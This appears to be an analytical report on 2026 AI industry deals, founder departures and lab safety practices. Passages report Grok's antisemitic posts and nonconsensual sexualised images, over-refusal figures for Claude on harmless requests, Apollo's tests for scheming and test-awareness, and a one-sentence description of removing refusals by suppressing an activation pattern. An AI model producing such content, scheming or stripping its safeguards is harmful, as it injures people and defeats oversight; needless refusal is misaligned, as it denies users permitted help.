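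SpaceX bought the whole group on February 2, 2026. The newsletter AI Central calls the deal the largest corporate merger on record. Musk said the purpose was to build "orbital data centers" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). The argument is that electricity limits how fast AI can grow on Earth, while solar power is nearly constant in orbit and SpaceX has the rockets to get there.

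SpaceX estimates that putting 100 gigawatts of computing into orbit each year would take thousands of launches and about a million tonnes of cargo. Its two Colossus data centres on the ground, which it believes are the largest AI training sites, together provide about one gigawatt.

Money was a more immediate reason for the merger. SpaceX's AI business had negative free cash flow of $14 billion in 2025, while its Starlink internet service produced virtually all of the company's positive cash flow, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. In June SpaceX went public and raised another $75 billion. The merger therefore gave xAI access to Starlink's earnings and, within about four months, to public investors.

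The financial reason for the merger explains its timing better than orbital data centres do, because it would justify the deal even if no data centre ever reached orbit. Musk may be serious about orbital data centres, but SpaceX already launches satellites for outside customers and could have launched them for a separate xAI.

By May, Musk was calling the AI business SpaceXAI. It had changed names again by November, when The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* referred to it as SpaceX Super Intelligence.

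The Cursor purchase began as a partnership in April 2026. SpaceX could either buy the start-up for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. Walking away would have cost SpaceX a sixth of the purchase price, so Fortune (2026) considered a purchase highly likely before SpaceX committed to one. SpaceX took up the option in June and completed the deal on August 14.

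The price was about twice the $29.3 billion at which investors had valued Cursor the previous November. One reason, according to AI Central, is that Cursor's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to roughly $4 billion in a year. SpaceX paid entirely in shares, so it kept its cash for chips and data centres.

The stated and financial reasons for the Cursor deal mostly agree. Cursor wanted access to SpaceX's chips to train stronger and cheaper models (Cursor, 2026). SpaceX wanted help with its own models, and Musk told Cursor's staff on the day the deal closed that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. The two companies were already working together. Cursor had been offering Grok 4.5, which it built with SpaceXAI in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*),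 and they released Grok 4.6 two days before the deal closed.

Cursor and SpaceX may have started sharing confidential data while they were still legally separate companies. In the weeks before the August launch of Grok Bot, a personal AI agent that Cursor was developing for SpaceX, Cursor's engineers found a potential problem. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes the inquiry that followed. The inquiry shows that staff took the possibility of a leak seriously, but it doesn't establish that one occurred.

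### The founders leave

Musk founded xAI with eleven other people, all of whom had left by mid-June 2026, according to 字母榜's *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026). Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI’s Founding Team* (2026) covers the first six departures.

| Founder | Left | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | April 2024 | Returned to OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | Joined Morph Labs, then founded Math Inc. |
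| Igor Babuschkin | Summer 2025 | Started a venture capital firm |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | Left because of Lyme disease and stayed on as an informal adviser |
| Tony Wu | February 9, 2026 | Had not announced a new job |
| Jimmy Ba | February 10, 2026 | Had not announced a new job |

Four of Musk's eleven co-founders left before SpaceX bought xAI, and the other seven left afterwards, most of them by late March. About a dozen senior engineers also left. Toby Pohlen left weeks after taking charge of Macrohard, a project to build an AI agent that could do any office job. xAI reportedly paused the project.

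On March 12 Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, as Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported. A month earlier he had said that a reorganisation "required parting ways with some people", so at least some of those who left were probably pushed out. He also apologised to talented applicants whom xAI had turned down, and he and a colleague began reviewing rejected applications again.

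Despite the timing, the public statements that Observer collected don't mention the merger as a reason for the departures, and several of the founders left on good terms. Vahid Kazemi, who worked on audio models, complained that all AI labs were building the same thing, and told NBC News that he regularly worked 12-hour days, including weekends and holidays. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) cites reported tensions over the pace of product development, and Musk's frustration that too few people used Grok's AI "companions". The merger and the departures may well have had the same cause. xAI was expensive and behind its rivals, and Musk responded by changing both its finances and its managers.

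SpaceX said little about this to investors. SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the June prospectus left out the founders' departures and Musk's post about rebuilding. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) notes that SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had criticised the company before. SpaceX did warn in general terms about staff turnover and personnel changes at its AI business.

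SOC's argument still has merit. The February deal valued xAI at $250 billion, and less than six weeks later Musk said the company had to be rebuilt. As with Inflection, much of the value lay in people who could leave, although xAI also owned huge data centres.

Of the founders whose next jobs Observer found, only Kosic went to another frontier lab. The others mostly started companies or joined small ones, so the departures did little to concentrate talent at xAI's main rivals. The cuts continued after the reorganisation. In November 2026 SpaceX laid off around 60 people, most of the team that worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator.

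### Safety before and after SpaceX

Most of what outsiders know about xAI's safety problems dates from before SpaceX bought the company. In the summer of 2025, xAI had to change Grok after it praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages on X. Late that year, Grok flooded X with sexualised images of real people without their consent, including some that allegedly showed children. Governments around the world began to look into it. After some delay, xAI said it had updated Grok to block such images.

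The company that made the images also ran the network that spread them. A social network with a different owner would have had good reason to cut Grok off. The earlier merger with X probably made little difference to this, because Musk already controlled both X and xAI.

xAI already had at least a draft safety framework when Grok made these images, but such frameworks mostly cover severe dangers like biological weapons. A lab could follow one closely and still release an image generator that humiliates people.

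Devin Kim's account suggests that xAI's safety problems went beyond images. Kim joined xAI in 2024 as an early employee and soon rose to a leadership position. In June 2026 he sued xAI and SpaceX, claiming that Ba had fired him the previous September, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. Kim says in the lawsuit that he repeatedly warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He also says that Musk expected proper safety testing but Ba ignored those instructions.

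These are one side's allegations, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment. The claim that Ba resisted safety measures is easier to believe because he led both research and safety at xAI. He was responsible for improving Grok quickly, and he could also decide how much to slow that work for testing.

Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised the November statement against Anthropic. The center's executive director, Dan Hendrycks, was still advising xAI on safety in February 2026. The center therefore has ties to xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, though Kim is suing xAI.

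Ba, the head of safety, resigned eight days after the SpaceX merger took effect. His departure may have hurt safety work or, if Kim is right about him, made it easier. The number of people doing that work before and after February, and their power to delay a release, would be much better evidence than one resignation.

In May 2026 xAI joined Google and Microsoft in agreeing to give the government early access to its models. SpaceX also had to describe Grok's dangers to investors when it went public. According to Particle News, it disclosed that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have looser safeguards, create extra legal and reputational risk. SpaceX had set aside roughly $530 million for probable losses in lawsuits, partly over sexualised images.

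A private xAI could have withheld that figure, so the listing made at least the legal cost of Grok's failures more visible. But SpaceX was describing a risk that shareholders faced, and a litigation reserve doesn't show whether Grok could help someone build a weapon. SpaceX had also still chosen to offer Grok's less restricted modes.

Musk's authority over safety decisions is now very secure. SpaceX expected him to hold about 82 percent of the votes after the listing, enough to elect the whole board. SpaceX's outside shareholders cannot overrule him, whereas Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation can, at least in principle, overrule the people who run those companies.

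### Renting computers to rivals

As a result of the merger, SpaceX now rents much of its computing power to labs that compete with Grok. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, more than 300 megawatts. It immediately raised its customers' usage limits for Claude, and doubled one of the main limits for Claude Code, its coding product.

Earlier in the year Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". After spending time with Anthropic's team, he wrote that "no one set off my evil detector" and that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2 (Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes both remarks). SpaceX also had a more practical reason to rent out Colossus 1, which worked badly for Grok but could still be useful to another company. SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to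 connect the site to its other data centres, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*.

A prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026) shows that Anthropic's agreements also cover some of Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training Grok 5 at the same time. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $45 billion if the arrangement lasts until May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

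Google signed a similar contract in June. It pays $920 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 to June 2029, a total of about $30 billion. Google called this "bridge capacity" to meet demand for its business products. Google, a competitor of SpaceX, also owns about 5 percent of the company, according to ETV Bharat's *Following Anthropic, Google Is Also Set To Pay SpaceX In Billions* (2026).

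These totals are misleading because either side can end the Anthropic deal on 90 days' notice, and Google can end its contract on the same notice from 2027. Musk described the Anthropic agreement as a 180-day lease that either party could cancel afterwards. According to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, he said SpaceX had asked for the short term because "we might need the compute back". SiliconANGLE (2026) puts contracted sales from the cloud agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter at $14.1 billion, less than a fifth of the $75 billion the two deals could bring in. The notice periods probably explain most of the difference.

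SpaceX already depends heavily on this income. Rentals brought in $1.6 billion of its AI business's $2.56 billion in revenue that quarter, though the AI business still lost $1.26 billion. One unnamed customer, apparently Anthropic, accounted for 19.5 percent of SpaceX's total revenue, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*.

Anthropic depends on SpaceX too. At the full rate, it pays $3.75 billion a quarter, equal to about 22 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If SpaceX took its chips back, Anthropic would have three months to replace them or ration its customers again. SpaceX would lose its largest AI customer, so ending the deal would hurt both companies. Google seemed unlikely to leave soon, since Musk said by late November that it wanted more capacity (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*).

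The race models don't cover a lab that rents its computers to the labs it is racing. The rentals help Anthropic and Google serve more customers, which frees their other chips for research, and SpaceX earns money when its rivals grow. This income could make SpaceX less eager to beat them, but it could also finance a much larger Grok. Musk wants to be able to take the computers back, which suggests he hasn't given up the race.

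### Who may use whose models

Cursor built its business on letting developers choose among models from several labs. Once SpaceX owned it, the other labs were selling their models to a competitor.

On August 28, two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end its contract with Cursor and proposed November 12 as the cut-off date. A change-of-control clause in the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel if Cursor got a new owner. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says that the company was giving the longest notice the contract allowed, but that Cursor would get none of OpenAI's future models.

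OpenAI's stated reason was that it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service. It said Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the network. It also cited Musk's admission under oath that xAI had "distilled" OpenAI's models, meaning it had trained a model on their answers. Musk called distillation standard practice in the industry. OpenAI added that it had to be more careful about who used its upcoming model, Astra.

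The admission makes OpenAI's fear reasonable. Cursor passes a huge number of coding questions and answers between developers and models, and its new owner trains a competing model to write code. But OpenAI also had a commercial motive it didn't mention, because its coding product, Codex, competes with Cursor.

Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" and that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic. Musk said he "couldn't care less" about the cut-off. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that developers could still use those models in Cursor by buying access directly from OpenAI or through a cloud company such as Amazon.

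Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown, by contrast, promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor on the same day (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*). Claude already handled a large share of Cursor's traffic, so Anthropic had much more to lose than OpenAI by leaving.

Anthropic had been far stricter the year before. In June 2025 it restricted Windsurf's access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI might buy the start-up. Two months later it cut off OpenAI after finding that OpenAI's staff had used Claude for internal benchmarking before a major launch. AI Central says Anthropic was enforcing a rule barring customers from using its models to build competing AI systems.

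That rule doesn't explain all three decisions. Windsurf lost access because of who might buy it, and OpenAI never completed the purchase. Cursor's new owner builds a competing model with Cursor's help, and Anthropic offered it more. Commercial interest fits the pattern better. OpenAI was Anthropic's closest competitor, while SpaceX is a weaker one that also controls some of the computers Claude runs on. Nothing public shows that the Colossus lease influenced the decision about Cursor, but Anthropic had an obvious reason to avoid a conflict with SpaceX.

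Customers left Scale AI after Meta bought into it because they feared what Meta might learn. In Cursor's case, the concern came from a company that supplied it with models and feared what Cursor's new owner might do with them.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index does not capture this effect either. A competition authority would have to assess which suppliers are likely to leave and how easily customers can follow them. Cursor's customers lose little if 5 percent of traffic has to take another route, but they would lose far more if Anthropic left.

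## New labs founded by departing researchers

Dozens of researchers have left large AI labs since 2024 to start their own, including Jeff Dean, who left Google in August 2026. Many of them hope to repeat the success of Anthropic's founders, who reached the frontier a few years after leaving OpenAI. None of the seven labs in this table had released a leading model by early December 2026.

| Lab | Founder and former employer | Public launch | First large funding | Stated aim | Legal form |
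|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | June 2024 | $1 billion | Safe superintelligence, with no other products | Private company |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, OpenAI | February 2025 | $2 billion | AI that people can understand and customise | Public benefit corporation |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, Meta | Late 2025 | About $1 billion | AI that understands the physical world | Private company |
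| Humans& | Former Anthropic and xAI staff | January 2026 | $480 million | New approaches to reinforcement learning | Private company |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, Google DeepMind | Early 2026 | $1.1 billion | AI that learns from its own experience | Private company |
| Recursive Superintelligence | Richard Socher and others, some from Meta | 2026 | $650 million | AI that improves itself | Private company |
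| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean and three colleagues, Google | August 2026 | $1.2 billion | Automated research | Public benefit corporation |

### How many labs and how much money

The best total comes from Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, which counts more than 40 research-led start-ups of this kind. It calls them NeoLabs and says they raised over $40 billion in three years. Radical's comparisons imply that about $37 billion of that arrived in the latest year, including about $26 billion in the latest six months.

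These labs still have far less money than the leaders. Radical puts the frontier labs' fundraising at nearly $400 billion, and Anthropic's stock-market listing alone raised about twice as much as all the new labs combined. Only about $15 billion went to new labs that pursue general intelligence. The other new labs specialise in fields such as biology or robotics.

Radical benefits if people think the field is booming. It has invested in several of the labs and co-led Discovery Loop's first funding round, and its article ends by inviting founders to get in touch. But it also expects most of the labs never to reach the frontier, which a firm that only wanted to promote them would not write.

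Keenable's *51 startups by frontier-lab alumni have raised $10M+* (2026) gives a much higher total, about $74 billion for 51 companies. Software compiled that list from web pages, and Keenable did not check it. The list also includes companies founded by a frontier lab's former staff regardless of what those companies make, so it is a poor count of labs. The table's figure for Recursive Superintelligence comes from this list and is less certain than the others.

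Radical counted more than 40 founders from Google DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs combined. Keenable ranks former OpenAI staff first by money raised. Both rankings could be right, since Sutskever and Murati each raised billions after leaving OpenAI.

### Why the founders left

Most of the newer labs began with a research idea that their founders thought the large labs were neglecting. LeCun believes today's models are good at generating content but weak at cause and effect and unreliable in the real world, according to TechCentral.ie's *Top researchers leave tech giants to launch their own start-ups* (2026). AMI Labs is therefore building "world models", which predict what will happen next in an environment instead of the next piece of text. Ineffable Intelligence wants models to learn by trial and error and rely less on what people have written.

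It is hard to pursue such ideas at a company that devotes most of its resources to one family of language models. Google and Meta both narrowed their focus in this way when they merged or cut back their research groups, which may have led some researchers to leave and found new labs. LeCun's departure soon after Meta's cuts at FAIR fits this explanation, but the timing alone doesn't establish it.

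Other founders wanted freedom from product deadlines or shareholders. SSI promised to "scale in peace", without frequent releases or competing for the top of the rankings. According to Nolan, Dean told the New York Times that a team outside a public company could make decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest. But start-ups also have investors, and a lab that has raised a billion dollars will eventually have to give them a return.

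Safety is most prominent in the two labs founded by former OpenAI executives. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) included it in its name, and Thinking Machines said it wanted to build safer and more reliable systems than its rivals. TechCentral.ie attributes the later labs mainly to research ideas and to commercial pressure at the founders' former employers.

The chance to own a large share of a company is an obvious attraction of founding one, though founders seldom mention it. Senior employees at Google can become rich, but they cannot get a comparable stake. Investors valued SSI at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product or revenue. Independence can also help a company win customers. The founders of Ricursive Intelligence (2025), a chip-design start-up unrelated to Recursive Superintelligence, had worked at Google and Anthropic. They thought chipmakers would trust a neutral partner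 more than a competitor.

### Thinking Machines and its lost co-founders

Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and launched Thinking Machines Lab five months later. The lab said it was founded mainly because knowledge of how to train frontier systems was concentrated in a few labs, which limited public debate about AI and people's ability to adapt it to their needs.

Thinking Machines Lab gained some of OpenAI's knowledge by hiring researchers from there. They made up about 20 of the new lab's first 30 researchers, according to Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*. In July 2025 the lab raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia and AMD, although it had no products yet (BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia and Jane Street back Mira Murati’s AI start-up* (2025)).

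Murati had five co-founders. Four of them left within 18 months of the launch.

| Co-founder | Left | New employer | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Late 2025 | Meta | Was leaving Meta by September 2026 |
| Barret Zoph | January 2026 | OpenAI | Joined its product organisation |
| Luke Metz | January 2026 | OpenAI | Moved to Meta in August 2026 |
| Lilian Weng | July 2026 | OpenAI | Joined work on AI that improves itself |

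The fifth was John Schulman, who had co-founded OpenAI and spent a few months at Anthropic. Other early employees left too. By April 2026 Meta had hired five members of the founding team, including Tulloch, according to NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab*.

Thinking Machines and OpenAI disagreed about how Zoph left. Murati told staff that Thinking Machines had dismissed him. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that OpenAI had been working on the hires for several weeks and that Zoph had told Murati he was thinking of leaving. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Weng stepped down because of stress and illness, then rejoined OpenAI within days.

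*Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) considers several explanations for the January departures from Thinking Machines. Large labs had more chips and could offer far more cash, as well as shares that employees could sell sooner. Thinking Machines had released only Tinker, a service for customising other developers' models, and some employees were frustrated that its product plans were unclear.

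A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures from Thinking Machines had more to do with money than anything else. The same person suggested that Simo saw a chance to damage the start-up's fundraising, because investors dislike seeing founders leave. Thinking Machines had reportedly been discussing a valuation of $50 billion. The account of OpenAI's motives comes from one anonymous person, and a desire to rehire good researchers would explain the offers just as well.

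OpenAI and Meta reversed part of the split by hiring people from the start-up, without buying it or paying for a licence. Merger control is poorly suited to this because people resigned one or two at a time over about nine months. The start-up's investors also fared worse than they would have in a hire-and-license deal, in which the buyer pays them something.

Thinking Machines lost experience and probably time when founders left, but it is still a separate company that makes its own release decisions. It had roughly 200 employees by July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*. They included Soumith Chintala, who had created a widely used AI programming tool at Meta and became the start-up's chief technology officer.

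On July 15, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open model with 975 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion at a time. The lab's *Inkling* (2026) states that the model is not the strongest available, open or closed, and recommends it as a base for customisation. On SWE-bench Pro, a hard programming test, Inkling scored 54 percent, compared with 80 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 62 percent for the Chinese open model GLM 5.2.

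In November a newer Thinking Machines model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 31 on the Intelligence Index, about half the leaders' scores. That is respectable for a company less than two years old, but it gives OpenAI and Google little reason to hurry. Under the race models, Thinking Machines hardly counts as a competitor yet.

### Discovery Loop and Alphabet's money

Dean founded Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, whom he had worked with for 14 to 30 years. The company wants to automate the cycle of proposing a hypothesis, running an experiment, judging the result and choosing the next experiment. It is starting with machine learning and plans to use its systems on its own research before selling them.

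In December, Discovery Loop closed a $1.2 billion funding round led by Radical and Khosla Ventures. CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* reports that the company had 43 people and had run more than 5,000 automated loops, in which AI agents tried to improve its models and infrastructure. It has begun sharing early results with a few companies.

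Dean also wrote that each employee was at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knew. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) notes that he gave no data for this. Readers also cannot learn much from a count of loops without knowing how many of them improved anything.

Alphabet was a founding investor, took part in the December round and supplies the company's cloud computing. The arrangement looks a little like a hire-and-license deal in reverse, because the staff left and their old employer kept a financial interest in their work. Google had good reason to agree, since OpenAI and Anthropic had each hired a leading Google researcher that summer, and owning part of Dean's new company was better than seeing him join one of them.

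Discovery Loop is probably more independent financially than in its computing. Two venture firms led the round and more than 200 individuals invested, so Alphabet cannot end the company by refusing to invest more. Google has more immediate power as a cloud supplier, because limiting the number of chips or raising their price would slow the 5,000 loops long before the company ran out of cash.

SSI shows that a lab can reduce this dependence. Alphabet was one of its investors, and SSI ran its research on Google's chips until it signed a deal with Nvidia in July 2026 (Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026)). Anthropic has also taken Google's money for years and competes with it fiercely. A lab can therefore accept investment from a former employer without becoming its subsidiary.

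To judge Discovery Loop's independence, outsiders would need to know the size of Alphabet's stake, whether Alphabet has a board seat or a veto, whether the cloud contract is exclusive, and whether Google gets early access to the results. Early access would matter most to other labs, because if Google could use Discovery Loop's improvements first, the split would in effect have given Google another research group.

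Alphabet now owns parts of Anthropic, SpaceX, SSI and Discovery Loop, all of which compete with Google or may do so. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such stakes should make Google slightly more careful, because it loses less if one of them wins. If Alphabet owned a tenth of a rival and cared only about profit, its enmity towards that rival would fall from 1 to about 0.9. The benefit is small, and the stakes could also weaken competition for customers.

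### Nvidia as investor and supplier

Nvidia has become even more important to the new labs than Alphabet. Radical finds that Nvidia is the most active corporate investor in them, and that computing typically accounts for well over half of a new lab's spending. In Radical's view, guaranteed access to chips is now harder to get than money.

Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced in March that Nvidia had made a "significant investment" and that the two companies would deploy at least one gigawatt of computing capacity, starting early in 2027. That is about as much as SpaceX's two Colossus data centres provide together. By September, Thinking Machines was in talks to raise another $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*).

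SSI's deal with Nvidia is similar. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* puts Nvidia's contribution at about $5 billion of the $7 billion raised. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* says that SSI had already raised more than $3 billion, which would bring the total above $8 billion, so at least one of these figures must be approximate. Nvidia and SSI expect SSI's computing power to grow tenfold within a year.

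Much of this money is likely to return to Nvidia as payment for chips. Unlike Google, Nvidia doesn't depend on any one family of models winning, and more labs mean more customers, so it has a reason to keep small labs in business. But it has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic (UA.News' *Nvidia’s private-company stakes rise to $65.5 billion*). When chips are scarce, Nvidia's decisions about whom to supply can affect both the leading labs and those trying to catch up.

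### Has Safe Superintelligence kept its promise?

Sutskever founded SSI with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy a month after leaving OpenAI. They promised to build one product, safe superintelligence, and to do nothing else until it was built. Gross left for Meta in 2025, but the company has so far kept to the plan, releasing no product in two and a half years.

This may not last. In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, said that the company planned to release its first model that month. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) collected other hints, including a post by a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, about a remarkable but unnamed new model. August passed without a public launch. Globes also reports that investors are thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, the pressure he wanted to avoid.

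Releasing a model would break SSI's original plan, but it might not make SSI less safe. Customers find faults that private tests miss, as Choi and colleagues' model assumes, and it is better to learn from a weak model than from a superintelligence. The more serious problem is that SSI published no research in its first two years, according to 机器之心. Nvidia got what Exame calls rare access to SSI's work before investing, but safety researchers at other labs have had nothing to check or use.

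Globes describes speculation that SSI's model can update its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while it reads a document. The weights of current models stay fixed after training, so a developer can release the same model it tested. If the rumour is true, SSI's model could change after passing its tests, and SSI would need a way to keep testing it. A lab devoted to safety could do useful work on this problem, but only if it shared its methods with others.

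### Thinking Machines' safety tests

Thinking Machines has published much more. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains how it tested Inkling before letting anyone download it. Four outside organisations also examined the model:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for example about self-harm.
- FAR.AI tested for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
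- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being tested.

Users can train an open model to stop refusing harmful requests, so Thinking Machines did this to its open model Inkling and tested what the resulting versions could do. They gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than open models already available. This is a much better test for an open model than counting refusals, because it measures how much help a determined criminal could get after removing the safeguards.

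Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares Inkling with other labs' models on FORTRESS, a safety test. On adversarial requests for dangerous help, Inkling scored 78 percent, compared with 36 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96 for Claude Fable 5. However, Claude scored only 55 percent on harmless requests, while Inkling scored 96, so some of Claude's extra safety came from refusing too readily.

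Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling added little risk beyond existing open models, but this is a weak standard for release. If every lab uses it, each release can be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass, because the comparison includes earlier releases. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, had already criticised OpenAI's similar test for its own open model as a moving target. An absolute limit, such as no useful help with a biological weapon, would prevent this drift.

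Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier. It calls the document a high-level framework, not a complete release standard, and has promised to add conditions for stopping a release. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the company's model card much shorter than he expected from an American lab.

When the company launched its next open model, Inkling 2 Small, on its own service in November, it did withhold the weights until outsiders had finished their safety tests, which it expected to take about a week (The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*). The delay was a small sacrifice, but the company was right to wait for the tests because it could not take the weights back once they were released.

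### Which laws apply

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. A common estimate of the number of operations is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters the model uses to process each token (a small piece of data) and D is the number of tokens it is trained on.

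Inkling uses 41 billion parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token puts its training compute at about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the European threshold. This estimate is too rough to establish that Inkling exceeds the threshold, although later stages of training would add to the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) names a European representative, as the Act requires of foreign developers, but says that the company has not signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. The company can comply with the Act in other ways.

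California's SB 53 uses a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ operations, so Inkling falls well below it. The law also requires developers to publish a safety framework only if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. This exempts small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of danger for labs that rely on investors' money. SSI sells nothing, so it could spend billions on training an extremely capable model without having to publish a framework.

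A federal bill modelled partly on California's law may leave a similar gap. Its full licensing scheme would apply only above very high thresholds for revenue and AI spending, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*.

The European rules don't depend on revenue, but they largely exempt research on models not yet on the market. This exemption matters for SSI and Discovery Loop, which have done most of their work in private. AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence, Recursive Superintelligence and Humans& will face the same tests of computing power, revenue and market release. The size of a funding round does not trigger either law.

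### More safety research or more dangerous methods?

More labs could mean more kinds of safety research. Thinking Machines points out that outsiders discovered some of the weaknesses of refusal training only because they could study open models directly. For example, they found that suppressing a single pattern in a model's internal activity can stop it from refusing requests. The company plans to give grants to safety researchers who use Tinker, which would let people without a frontier lab's budget experiment on large models.

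Labs with unusual methods could also make AI less uniform. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms whose systems share the same faults are more likely to race to the bottom. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence may therefore add less racing pressure than another company training a conventional language model. Thinking Machines is more conventional, and even used a Chinese open model, Kimi K2.5, to generate some of Inkling's early training data.

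A new method can make existing safety tools useless. A world model that plans by predicting future states may have no written reasoning to monitor, so its developer would need another way to find out what goal the model is planning toward.

Researchers also take methods with them when they change labs. Metz worked at Thinking Machines, OpenAI and Meta within two years. Employees must keep trade secrets, but they remember which experiments failed, and this knowledge saves a competitor months. It can also help safety teams, though most of the researchers in these bidding wars are valuable because they know how to make models more capable.

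The most worrying method is the automation of AI research. Recursive Superintelligence and Discovery Loop were both founded to pursue it, and Weng returned to OpenAI to work on it. In Gan's model, this automation starts the takeoff period. Inc. Russia reports that safety specialists are concerned it could greatly accelerate AI development, but notes that there is no evidence that Discovery Loop can build stronger generations of models without people.

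I think the new labs have barely changed the level of danger so far, because most of them are far behind. Automated research could change that faster than ordinary growth would. Discovery Loop also plans to sell its systems, and if they work, a customer could speed up its own AI research without hiring anyone from a frontier lab.

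## Outside the United States: Cohere and Aleph Alpha, and China's labs

In April 2026 the Canadian company Cohere agreed to buy Aleph Alpha, which many Germans had once hoped would be their answer to OpenAI. The Canadian and German governments backed the deal because they wanted an alternative to American AI. China already has several labs that provide one. They compete with each other using far fewer advanced chips than the leading American labs have, and they give away many of their models. A merger or a pause among American labs would leave the Chinese labs free to continue developing AI.

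### The terms of the merger

Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, trains language models and sells them to businesses and governments. Aleph Alpha started in Heidelberg the same year. The two companies announced their deal on April 24 and signed an agreement on September 16.

Cohere's shareholders will get about 90 percent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 percent, according to a German press report relayed in CNA's *Canada's AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe*. At the reported value of $20 billion, that makes Aleph Alpha worth roughly $2 billion. Both companies call the deal a merger, but The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin, creating a $20 billion* calls it an acquisition in substance and suggests that the word "merger" suited both governments politically.

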